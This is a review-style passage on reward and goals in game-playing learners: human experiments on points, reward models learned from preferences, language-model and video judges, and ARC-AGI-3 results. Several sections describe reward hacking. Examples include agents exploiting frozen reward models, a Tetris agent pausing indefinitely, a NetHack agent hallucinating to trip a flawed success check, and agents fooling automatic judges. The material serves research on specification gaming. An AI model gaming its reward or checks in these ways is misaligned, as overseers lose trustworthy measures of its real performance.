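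Points may also have an advantage unrelated to reward, because "+1" is easier to read than an intricate pattern. The researchers suggested testing this with green and red marks. Baribault and Collins (2020), in *Differences in learning process dynamics when rewards are familiar versus instructed*, found that people learned more slowly from goal images than from points on average, but some showed no difference or learned faster from goal images.

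The brain seems to respond similarly to points and to new images that serve as goals. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2022), in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, scanned people as they learned from each. The images produced reliable reward-like signals in circuits that use dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward. These signals were more reliable when the prefrontal cortex, which helps people keep a plan in mind, had responded more strongly to the goal beforehand. In one part of the striatum, a reward area deep in the brain, the signal for goal images was not statistically significant, but a whole-brain comparison found no difference between images and points.

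People can learn from points even when earning one counts as a failure. In *When 0 is good*, Pan, Molinaro and Collins (2025) told 90 people to aim for "+1" in some blocks and "+0" in others. Participants chose the right key 83% of the time when aiming for 1 and 77% when aiming for 0, and the gap narrowed with practice. A number's value to a learner therefore depends on her goal, although overriding its usual meaning takes some effort.

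The best model of these choices contained no reinforcement learning. It combined working memory, which picks up the right key quickly but forgets it, with a habit-like process that makes a person more likely to press a key mainly because they have pressed it before. DQN gradually adjusts its estimates of future points, whereas these participants may have remembered the answers. The task made remembering easy, since each image had one right key and there were at most six images at a time, but a game of skill might not.

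### How practice simplifies a goal

In *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Molinaro and Collins explain why a steady goal takes less mental effort than a changing one. They think people gradually replace a detailed goal with a simple rule for recognising it. A student aiming for an intricate purple pattern may notice that she only has to check whether the picture is purple. Once she has stored that rule in long-term memory, she can apply it without thinking and use her working memory to learn the keys.

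They support this with six experiments, two of which reanalyse the 2023 data. In the first, 54 students learned in blocks that used one to four different pairs of goal and nongoal patterns. Each trial used only one pair, which students saw just beforehand, so they never had to hold more than one goal in mind at a time. They still learned less well as the number of pairs increased. They did better with points than with even a single pair.

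This could mean only that people do better with goals they have seen more often. In the second experiment, 51 students therefore saw every goal equally often, but some sets of goals followed a simpler rule. The researchers used eight figures that differed in shape, colour and whether they were filled in. In some blocks, a single feature identified every goal, such as being filled in, while in others students had to consider all three features together. They learned the keys better when the rule was simple. In a further experiment, showing the goals more often did not help when there were too many to keep in mind.

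Students who recognised success faster in one condition than in another also tended to learn better in that condition, which also fits the theory. This is only a correlation, but the speed of their key choices showed little or no such link, so differences in alertness alone probably don't explain it.

If the theory is right, points are easy to learn from partly because "more is better" is a very simple rule that most people have used for years.

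Molinaro and Collins connect their theory to value capture, Nguyen's term for a simple measure replacing a richer value. A simplified goal saves mental effort, so people may prefer it even if it leads them away from what they first intended. Their experiments don't test this, because the simple rule always identified the goals correctly, so students never had to choose between an easier rule and a more accurate one. The researchers also chose the goals, and people may treat their own goals differently.

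### How much a point counts

Each success in those experiments earned one point, whereas a game may award 50 points for one action and 1,000 for another. People seem to give these differences less weight than simply adding up the points would. In *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (2023), Molinaro and Collins reanalysed an experiment in which 800 people chose between pairs of symbols. In some pairs, each symbol gave either 10 points or nothing, and in others, either 1 point or nothing. The better symbol in each pair gave points 75% of the time and the worse one 25%.

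The experimenters later asked people to choose between the worse symbol from a 10-point pair and the better symbol from a 1-point pair. The first averaged 2.5 points per choice and the second 0.75, but people chose the first just 42% of the time.

Molinaro and Collins explain this by supposing that people learn from a mixture of two rewards:

reward = ω × success + (1 − ω) × points

Success is 1 if the person got the best result available and 0 if she didn't, and ω (omega) is the weight she gives it. The average weight was 0.56. As an illustration, count 10 points as 1 and 1 point as 0.1, and treat any payout as a success. The two symbols are then worth

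- worse symbol, 10-point pair: 0.25 × (0.56 × 1 + 0.44 × 1) = 0.25
- better symbol, 1-point pair: 0.75 × (0.56 × 1 + 0.44 × 0.1) ≈ 0.45

The second symbol wins because it succeeds more often. This resembles reward clipping in Atari agents, which counts every gain as 1. People appear to do something partly similar without being told to.

A rival theory is that people rescale each result between the worst and best available. The two theories make different predictions for three options worth about 14, 50 and 86 points. Rescaling gives the middle option a value of (50 − 14) / (86 − 14) = 0.5, while the success signal treats it as a miss, just like the worst option. Molinaro and Collins ran this experiment with 50 people and then repeated it, and the model with a success signal fitted better. In the data from 800 people, it was the best model for only about a third, though none of the four other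 models was best for more than a fifth.

### Comparing agents with recorded players

People in these experiments were told what counted as success or got points for every choice. Matusch and colleagues instead used recordings of people playing three Atari games and doing a tree-chopping task in Minecraft, and checked which agents behaved most like the players. Some agents learned from the game's reward, from curiosity or from both. For comparison, one agent acted at random and one did nothing. There were 26 combinations of agent and game.

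The researchers shrank every screen to 8 by 8 squares in four shades of grey. They then measured how far an agent's screens overlapped with the human players':

similarity = different images that both saw / different images that either saw

If the people saw 100 different images and the agent saw 300, with 50 in common, the similarity is 50/350, or about 0.14. For each combination, the researchers also calculated the game reward, input entropy (how varied the screens were), information gain (how much the agent could learn about the game's workings) and empowerment (how much its actions affected what came next). The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with similarity to people, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

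| Game | Game reward | Input entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Seaquest | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Minecraft | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| All four | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Overall, the variety of screens an agent saw predicted its similarity to human players better than its reward did. Matusch and colleagues therefore recommend intrinsic rewards for agents meant to behave like human players. But reward was the best predictor in Minecraft, and overall it did about as well as empowerment. The results for single games are not statistically significant, because each is based on only five or seven agents.

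We can't tell from the overlap measure why anyone visited a screen. An agent that explores widely will reach many of the same places as people, whether those people were curious or collecting points. Images that only the agent saw count against it, but an agent that never leaves the first room can't overlap much with people who did. Including the agent that did nothing also strengthens the correlations, because it came last on almost every measure.

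A different measure of similarity, which compares how often each image came up, lowered the correlation with reward from 0.67 to 0.26 and the one with entropy from 0.89 to 0.77. Entropy's advantage over reward is therefore fairly robust, though the exact figures depend on the measure. None of the agents was very similar to people. The highest overlap was about 3.5%, in Breakout. The researchers didn't know what instructions the human players had received, so some of them may have been trying to score.

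In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent that played most like people learned from both points and novelty. Its overlap with human play was 1.2%, compared with 0.8% for the same kind of agent learning from novelty alone and 0.7% for one that learned from points alone. People may well combine the two, but a comparison of three agents is weak evidence that they do.

### Points as an incentive

Points can also make people work harder at something they already know how to do. In *Towards understanding the effects of individual gamification elements on intrinsic motivation*, Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues (2017) asked 273 people to describe the mood of 15 abstract paintings by typing tags. One group saw no score. A second earned 100 points per tag. People in a third group could also compare their points with those of four invented players, and people in a fourth gained a level when they reached each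 of those players' scores. Afterwards everyone rated how interesting and enjoyable the task was, as a measure of intrinsic motivation.

| Condition | People | Average tags | Tag quality (1 to 3) | Intrinsic motivation (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 68 | 54 | 1.44 | 4.8 |
| Points | 75 | 64 | 1.39 | 4.5 |
| Points and leaderboard | 65 | 76 | 1.42 | 4.8 |
| Points and levels | 65 | 73 | 1.44 | 4.8 |

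Points increased the number of tags by nearly a fifth, and the leaderboard and levels increased it further, probably because they gave people targets to reach. None of them significantly changed the quality of the tags, how competent people felt or how much they enjoyed the task. Mekler and colleagues concluded that the points worked as an outside incentive.

The scoring may explain why people felt no more competent. It counted tags regardless of whether they suited the painting, and nobody knew what a good total was. The task was also easy, so a high score did little to show skill. A game in which points are hard to earn might give a different result. The study took about 22 minutes, and in a longer study the extra effort might have faded as the novelty wore off.

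*Gamification Absolved?* (2014) reports that an earlier study by the same group did find better tags with game elements. In that study, the researchers judged quality by the share of nonsense tags, such as "the". In the 2017 study, they removed such tags before rating the rest, so they would have missed this kind of improvement.

Some psychologists worry that rewards can make people less willing to do something for its own sake. They call this the undermining effect. In *Neural basis of the undermining effect of monetary reward on intrinsic motivation* (2010), Murayama and colleagues tested it with a game in which the player tries to stop a watch at exactly five seconds. A version in *Neural Basis of Intrinsic Motivation* allows an error of 70 milliseconds, which the researchers chose so that people would win about half the time.

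Murayama and colleagues paid one group for good performance in a first session and then stopped paying. A second group played both sessions without performance pay. The paid group chose to play less often when they were free to do something else. Activity in the front of the striatum and in prefrontal areas declined along with their interest.

This doesn't contradict the tagging study. Murayama and colleagues removed a reward and watched what people did next. Mekler and colleagues asked people how they felt straight after a task with points, and nobody had the chance to carry on without points. *Gamification Absolved?* likewise says the group's earlier results "don't disprove the undermining effect".

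Money also differs from points, which usually buy nothing. In *The brain correlates of the effects of monetary and verbal rewards*, Albrecht, Abeler and colleagues (2014) summarise earlier research in which people experienced performance pay as controlling, while praise for their competence could make them feel more in charge of what they did. A score could have either effect. A player who checks whether she has beaten her previous best is using it as information, but if she has to reach a quota, the same number may feel like pressure. To avoid pressure, Mekler and colleagues told people only that their score would help them estimate their contribution.

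Reward and interest can also coexist. *Neurocognitive effects of interest on reward valuation and effort investment* (2026) cites evidence that both engage the same dopamine circuits and notes that the balance between them can shift over time. People may also need incentives less than they expect, according to *People underestimate their capability to motivate themselves without performance-based extrinsic incentives* (2022).

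### Changing what earns points

If points direct effort, a designer might improve people's play by using a better scoring rule. Rucker, Watson and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Human Apprenticeship Learning via Kernel-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a 15-second game in which players move a cursor over targets that vanish after a second. They wanted people to touch as many targets as possible but told them only to earn points.

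The researchers recorded a strong player, who touched about 60 targets a game, and a weak one, who touched about 20. A program inferred rewards that would explain each player's movements and produced two sets of points per player. In these sets, a target's value depended on factors such as its position and the cursor's speed. New players could see the value from how much of the target was filled in. For a control group, every target was worth one point.

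| Source of the points | Average touches, experiment 1 | Average touches, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control, one point each | 31.9 | 33.1 |
| Strong player, first set | 35.1 | 33.4 |
| Strong player, second set | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Weak player, first set | 33.0 | 35.1 |
| Weak player, second set | 30.0 | 33.0 |

In the first experiment, which had usable data from 1,078 players, one set of points from the strong player raised performance by about three touches. But the researchers had recruited each group at a different time, so the groups may have differed in other ways. When they assigned 2,021 players at random, that advantage almost vanished. Only one set, from the weak player, raised performance significantly above the control group's. The researchers had originally expected his points to make people play worse, but after the first experiment they predicted that this set would help.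 Its advantage (p = 0.034) would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four sets.

The control group's score already measured the goal perfectly, since each touch earned one point. When the researchers trained a program on each version, the control group's score also led to the most touches. An expert's points could help people only by showing them how to play, such as which targets to go for first, and 15 seconds gave them little time to work that out.

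There is therefore stronger evidence that points mark success clearly than that a cleverly designed score teaches skill. In the key-pressing experiments, students could tell they were right only from the points or the pattern, so it mattered how easy that feedback was to read. A Frostbite player can also watch the igloo grow, so would probably lose less than those students if the score disappeared. Points also direct effort, but only towards what they count. The people tagging paintings earned points for quantity, and they produced more tags but not better ones.

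## Does learning the objective from people do better than the score?

Someone watching a game can judge things the score doesn't measure. For example, she can see that a boat circling a lagoon isn't racing, whatever its score. Researchers turn these judgements into a reward by training a second program, called a reward model, to predict them. The agent then maximises the reward model's predictions instead of the score.

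### Turning choices into a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, did this for seven Atari games. They blacked out the score and didn't tell the agent when it lost a life or the game ended, so it could learn the goal only from people. The raters were contractors who first played the game for five minutes and read a short description of good play. Training repeats four steps:

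1. The agent plays, and the program picks two clips of its play, each 1.7 seconds long.
2. A person chooses the clip in which better things happen, calls it a tie or says she can't tell. This takes her three to five seconds.
3. The reward model, a neural network that gives each moment of play a number, adjusts its numbers to fit the choices so far.
4. The agent trains on those numbers, and its new play supplies the next clips.

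The third step needs a formula that links choices to rewards:

P(person prefers A to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Here R(A) is the predicted reward added up over clip A, R(B) is the same for clip B, and e is about 2.718. If R(A) is 2 and R(B) is 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person picks A. If the person then picks B, training lowers the predicted rewards in A and raises those in B. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

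Because people sometimes press the wrong key, the researchers assumed that 10% of choices are random, which lowers the 73% to 0.9 × 73% + 5% ≈ 71%. Without this allowance, one careless answer about two very different clips could distort the model badly.

Once the model has learned from enough choices, it can rate play that nobody has judged. The raters saw less than 1% of what the agent did, and 5,500 comparisons took about five hours.

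### How the agents compared with score-trained ones

In the racing game Enduro, the agent that learned its objective from people did better than the same kind of agent trained on the score. An agent that drives at random seldom overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score. The human raters tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, which gave the agent something to learn from much earlier.

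The method fell short in other games. With human raters, the agent never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Breakout and Space Invaders, agents did worse than score-trained ones even when a program replaced the raters and always chose the clip with more points. In Pong and the shooting game BeamRider, agents trained with this program did nearly as well as the score-trained ones.

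Christiano and colleagues measured all these results in points, so they tested whether people's choices can replace the score, not whether those choices express a better goal. Their instructions to raters also stayed close to the scoring rules. For Enduro, they told raters to favour passing as many cars as possible.

A separate experiment shows the advantage of human judgement more clearly. The researchers wanted an Enduro agent to drive alongside the other cars without overtaking, which the score doesn't reward. After about 1,300 comparisons, the agent stayed almost exactly level with the other cars for a substantial part of the game, although changes in the scenery confused it.

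However, short clips limit what people can judge. Raters had instructions to ignore how the agent got into a situation and consider only what happened in the clip. A CoastRunners rater would notice a boat on fire or going the wrong way. But a 1.7-second clip of a boat hitting a target might look the same whether the boat was racing or circling.

### Adding demonstrations

Raters can't reward good play that the agent never shows them. In Montezuma's Revenge, where random play almost never earns a point, agents made no progress when they learned from raters' comparisons alone. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) therefore had agents imitate recordings of an expert before learning from comparisons. The combination did better than imitation alone in seven of nine games.

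In most of the experiments, a program chose the clip that earned more points. The table compares average scores for agents that learned from these choices with scores for the same kind of agent trained directly on the points. Both groups had the expert's recordings.

| Game | Reward learned from comparisons | Game's own score |
|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 |
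| H.E.R.O. | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 |

Training on the score worked better than training on the learned reward in these last four games and in the three others. The learned reward was at a disadvantage because it came from at most 6,800 comparisons, covering less than 1% of the agent's play, while the score-trained agent received a reward for every step.

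Comparisons also don't record how much better one outcome is than another. A rater who prefers 100 points to 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 11 to 10, much as reward clipping treats all gains alike. In Seaquest, the choices did not show how much more bringing divers to the surface is worth than shooting enemies. The agent never learned to come up for air, partly because the penalty for dying was small compared with what it gained by staying underwater to shoot.

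Human raters did about as well as the automatic rater in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons, and they sometimes rewarded what they thought would help. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human rater marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score does not do, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about points, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit at the restart. The healing reward in Pokémon Red failed for a similar reason, because its designers also rewarded something that usually helps.

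### When the reward model stops learning

Ibarz and colleagues then took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them and used them to train new agents from scratch. Having a finished reward model from the start did not make any agent do significantly better, and in H.E.R.O., Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye the agents did much worse. Their predicted reward rose dramatically while their actual scores collapsed.

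Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had learned only from early play, which contained no such rallies, so it had not learned that they were bad.

### Goals from recordings, words and brain signals

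People can also reveal what they want without comparing clips. For *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, Murphy (2013) recorded himself playing Nintendo games and had a program look for values in the console's memory that went up as he played. The program ordered these values by importance, like the digits of a number. When Mario goes from World 1-4 to World 2-1, the level number drops from 4 to 1, but this counts as progress because the world number comes first. The program then searched for button presses that would raise the same values.

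Murphy's program learned from a recording of his play which numbers in the game's memory rose, but not which of them he cared about. In Super Mario Bros., it often had Mario jump onto a ledge for some coins and stay in the dead end until time ran out. After Murphy corrected an error in how the program weighted the values, Mario took the coins, came back down and finished the level. In Tetris, the program stacked pieces badly, probably because placing each one earned a few points. Just before losing, it paused the game and never resumed.

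Written instructions can provide a reward too. In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) gave agents extra reward in Montezuma's Revenge when their actions matched a written instruction. Across 15 tasks, these agents succeeded 60% more often on average than agents with the same amount of practice but no instructions.

Raters may not need to respond deliberately. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Xu, Agarwal and colleagues used scalp electrodes to detect the brain signal that follows when people see a mistake. They used this signal as feedback for agents in simple navigation games, and a detector trained on one game also worked on others.

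*Read and Reap the Rewards* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) presented Read and Reward, a system in which a language model uses the advice already written in an Atari game's manual to judge whether touching an object is good or bad. The agent receives this judgement as a reward in addition to the score. In Skiing, the agent needed about a thousandth as much practice as Agent57.

### Letting a language model judge

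A language model can make far more comparisons than a person has time for. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used Llama 2, a language model made by Meta, to judge play in NetHack. The game shows a short message, such as "The door opens," on 10% to 20% of its screens. They gave Llama 2 pairs of these messages and asked which one suggested better play. They then trained a reward model on its choices, using the same kind of formula as Christiano and colleagues. To discourage repetition, they reduced a message's reward each time it recurred in the same game.

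An agent trained only on Motif's reward got a higher NetHack score than one trained on the score itself. The score-trained agent rushed down to the dungeon's more dangerous levels, while the Motif agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. An agent trained on both rewards scored highest.

As in Enduro, the learned reward gave better feedback. Opening a door often leads to new discoveries, and Motif rewards the agent for opening it, before it scores any points. But the result doesn't show that Llama 2 provided a better definition of the goal, because the standard prompt mentioned maximising the score, killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. Agents still did well without these hints, though not as well as with them.

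The judge is also easy to redirect. When the researchers added a sentence telling Llama 2 to prefer agents that maximise their gold, the new agent collected about twice as much gold. A sentence favouring combat increased kills by 150%, but one favouring descent increased the depth agents reached by only 17%.

### Hallucinating the oracle

Klissarov and colleagues also gave agents a task with a reward of 50 for finding the oracle, a character more than five levels down. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. An agent trained on both this reward and Motif's succeeded about 30% of the time, even though it almost never left the first level.

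The agent had learned to wait for a monster called a yellow mold, kill it and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating character sees monsters as other creatures. The agent then stood near a monster without attacking, and if the monster happened to look like the oracle, the software recorded a success.

The loophole was in the hand-written check for success, not in Llama 2's judgements, but the agent trained only on the task's reward never found it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports the researchers' suggestion that Motif's reward led the agent to explore more deeply and reach rarer parts of the game. If so, the better feedback made the agent capable enough to exploit a flawed objective.

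Klissarov and colleagues then reworded the prompt, barely changing its meaning, and the new agent went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. There was no obvious way to tell beforehand which prompt would lead to the trick.

### Judges that watch video

*SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent based on Google's Gemini models that plays 3D games with a keyboard and mouse. The agent practised ASKA, a Viking survival game that was not part of its earlier training. After each attempt at a task, a separate Gemini model acted as judge. It watched the video and rated the attempt from 0 to 100, according to whether the agent had done the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The team adjusted the judge's instructions until its ratings fitted human preferences on a small set of videos.

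A rating of 50 counted as success. SIMA 2 reached it on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks at first and eventually on all of them. Its average rating also passed that of experienced human players. But the same judge supplied the reward and measured the improvement, so an agent that had learned only to get high ratings from that judge, without getting better at the tasks, would have produced the same result.

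In a second, more convincing test, Gemini both chose and judged the practice tasks. The researchers then instructed the trained agent themselves as it worked through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) shows why an outside check matters. A model that interprets images judged an agent on a nut-assembly task and often reported success too early. As the agent trained on these reports, its predicted reward rose, but it never completed the task.

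Other researchers are trying to get more useful judgements from such models. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model to rate single moments and another to judge whether the agent had just moved closer to its goal or further away. Their method beat earlier ones based on image-reading models in tests that included Minecraft. In *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset*, Schmid and Frosio (2026) had a model label recorded play with rewards that people had defined, so they didn't need access to the game's code. They could then set the trained agent to aim for a higher or lower return, though they reported difficulties in these early experiments.

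### Can people correct the reward in time?

A learned reward is still a number for the agent to maximise. It predicts what a judge would say, but the prediction may be wrong, or the judge may be wrong about the goal. The general results on proxies apply to it as they do to a game's score.

Defenders of the approach reply that people can correct a learned reward during training. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they stopped updating the reward model. With regular updates, an agent's score sometimes dipped temporarily as its predicted reward rose. Once an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips shown to the rater, and the model learned from the rater's choices to predict a lower reward for it.

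This is a good reply, because the reward model only has to be accurate about what the agent does now and what it might try next, not about every possible policy. Designers can also rewrite a handmade reward, but they first have to work out what is wrong with it, while a rater only has to say which of two clips is better.

Most of the evidence, though, comes from runs in which a program made the choices by reading the game's score. A good-looking clip could not make that program mistake a bad outcome for a good one, but it can mislead human raters and language models. For example, a person shown the hallucinated oracle would have to notice the abbreviation "Hallu" at the bottom of the screen to avoid this mistake.

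Raters also have to see an exploit in the clips before they can correct it. If the exploit takes up 1% of the agent's play and the clips are chosen at random, it appears in about 2% of pairs (1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02). Ibarz and colleagues asked for comparisons less often as training went on, reaching roughly an eleventh of the starting rate by 50 million steps. Raters were therefore checking least often when the agent was most skilled, even though more capable agents tend to find more loopholes.

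Automatic judges make frequent checking easier. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computer programs through the screen, describes a system called WebRL that trains its reward model on the agent's own recent behaviour. In another system, ProRe, the judge tests the live environment for evidence of success instead of relying on a record of what the agent did. A judge like that could check whether the NetHack agent was really on the oracle's level. According to the survey, keeping judges reliable while an agent keeps training against them is an open problem.

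## Can machines work out a game's goal, and do they then pursue it?

Reward models and automatic judges give an agent an objective that somebody else has worked out. People often work out the objective themselves, as most players did in the platform game from which Dubey and colleagues had removed the score. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems, launched a much larger test of this ability. Its 135 new games come with no instructions and no stated goal beyond winning.

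### Games without instructions

The Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. She has at most five keys, an undo button and the option of clicking on a square. The game waits for each move, so reflexes don't matter. Every game has at least six levels, and a level ends when the player meets a condition that she has to discover.

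The designers left out numbers, letters, recognisable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go", so players lack many of the clues that help a newcomer to Frostbite. They can still assume that objects persist, that objects may collide or block each other, and that some are pursuing something.

AI systems and people get the same short prompt, which includes the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Both are told to win, but have to find out what winning involves. There is no running score, so the clearest sign of success is that a level ends and another begins. The first level is deliberately easy, but random play should solve each later level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, so a learner whose only feedback came from finishing levels would get very little.

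### How people did

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 458 members of the public who played at a test centre in San Francisco. They had 90 minutes and one attempt at each game, and received about $130 plus $5 for every game they solved.

The organisers revised or dropped games that were too hard, so that at least two people solved each game in the final set. Their statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore partly describes how they chose the games, and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. In the 25 games that the Foundation published, which are easier than the hidden ones, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All 10 people who tried r11l solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35.

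People can understand much of a game without solving it. At least ten of the 14 people who tried bp35 got through six or more of its nine levels, so they had evidently worked out a good deal. In ka59, by contrast, three of the ten players never finished the first level, and two more finished only the first.

The payment scheme also had a loophole. Participants earned $5 for each game they solved and had only 90 minutes to play, so skipping hard games was a sensible way to earn more. A few participants did give up quickly on hard games and move on to easier ones. The organisers thought these participants had misunderstood the payments and excluded their sessions, but they may have understood the scheme correctly.

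### The organisers correct their own score

The organisers wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns a new game, so they compare its number of actions with a human standard:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If people need 10 actions and the AI takes 100, it scores (10/100)² = 0.01, or 1%. Later levels count for more because they are harder to pass without understanding the game. In official tests, the software stops an AI once it has used five times as many actions on a level as people need.

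Three weeks after the launch, ARC Prize changed the human standard in the formula from the second-best player's action count on each level to the median action count of those who finished the level. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and a wrong guess ruled out the shortest solution, so the old standard reflected luck as well as reasoning.

They also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. Under the old limit, someone who fell short of the standard on one level couldn't get full marks for the game, even if they easily beat it on every other level. They kept a limit because an AI that found a two-action exploit in a 20-action level would otherwise distort the result for the whole game. Together, the changes added only about half a percentage point to scores.

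A system can also get a perfect score without inferring anything. The Foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves people had made. The Foundation therefore uses only hidden games for official results.

### Winning with the wrong theory

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the highest of the four leading models the Foundation tested. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published in May, uses 160 recordings of two newer models to investigate why scores were so low. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%.

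The models often noticed what an action did but not what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a container and then dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Within six moves, Opus 4.7 had worked out which key turned the container and which applied the paint, but it never combined them to copy the pattern. The models also treated unfamiliar games as versions of Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. Prior knowledge had similarly misled people who assumed that a princess was the goal.

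Opus 4.7 won the first level of ka59 in 37 actions, but its reasoning shows that it had misread the game. It thought that clicking teleported the character it controlled, and the level could be won despite this mistake. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

The first level of ka59 was ambiguous in the same way as the CoinRun levels in which the coin was always on the right, because success was consistent with both the true rule and a false one. Opus won that level under the false rule and did not drop it when the second level contradicted it.

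### From under 1% to almost 100%

Part of the models' trouble came from the test software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the software discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. In long games, it also lost its oldest moves.

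OpenAI changed the set-up to keep the model's reasoning and to summarise long histories instead of cutting them off. Its GPT-5.6 Sol model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated from the published recordings that the average human tester would have scored 48%. The company had an interest in showing that the test had underrated its model, but François Chollet, the benchmark's designer, accepted such general-purpose settings. According to The Decoder, his condition was that testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

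In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a far larger advance. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% when the software also carried the model's reasoning forward. A separate run at the highest effort setting scored 98.6%. In that run, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

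The median includes only people who finished the level, so it is a harder standard for the model than a median of all players would be. However, the measure counts only actions, not how much thinking goes into each one. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

Astra kept a compact record of each game in a notation it invented as it played. In one game, it listed the lengths of the moving parts, the position of each control and the order in which it planned to use them. When the testers also let it write and run code, it wrote separate programs for a maze game's walls, guards and patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. EMPA had also won simple games by building a theory and planning with it, but its makers had given it a suitable language for its theories.

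Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed this as support for the explicit world models he had long argued AI needed. He added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, and he expected problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

The organisers found that once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it plays about as efficiently as people do. They had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even after learning to solve the games. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an agent that writes search programs. The agent cleared 143 of the 183 public levels, and on the typical cleared level it used 23% fewer actions than the human standard. It failed to clear the other 40, so the main difficulty seems to be understanding a game.

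Other systems soon caught up. ARC Prize's list of results gives the best score for each model, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the scores in the standard set-up:

| Model | Release listed | Standard set-up | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

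Smaller systems can also do well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one based on a freely available model that runs without internet access on a single graphics card. It tests an idea about the rules by trying a few actions at a time, then records in a file whether it confirmed the idea or ruled it out. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

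Machines can therefore work out what winning requires in an unfamiliar game without a score. This supports the view that a learner with enough other evidence doesn't need points. The result doesn't show that such a learner can develop without reward, because OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train Astra before it played these games. The prompt also told the models to win, so they had to work out what winning meant but didn't have to choose an aim. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, which is one reason ARC Prize gives for not treating the result as proof of general intelligence.

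### When the goal is known and the rules are hidden

In *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, players of the 20 text games know the goal and see a score at the end of each attempt, but have to discover the rules, some of which defy common sense. In an office game, for example, players get promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch rather than by working hard.

Each player makes five attempts at a normal game and ten at a hard one. To compare games, the researchers express scores as a percentage of a reference score, which is the best possible score in most games. The table shows the highest score players reached in any attempt and their average over all attempts, with hard games given extra weight.

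| Player | Highest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Best three people in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 |
| All participants | 43.6 | 31.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 |

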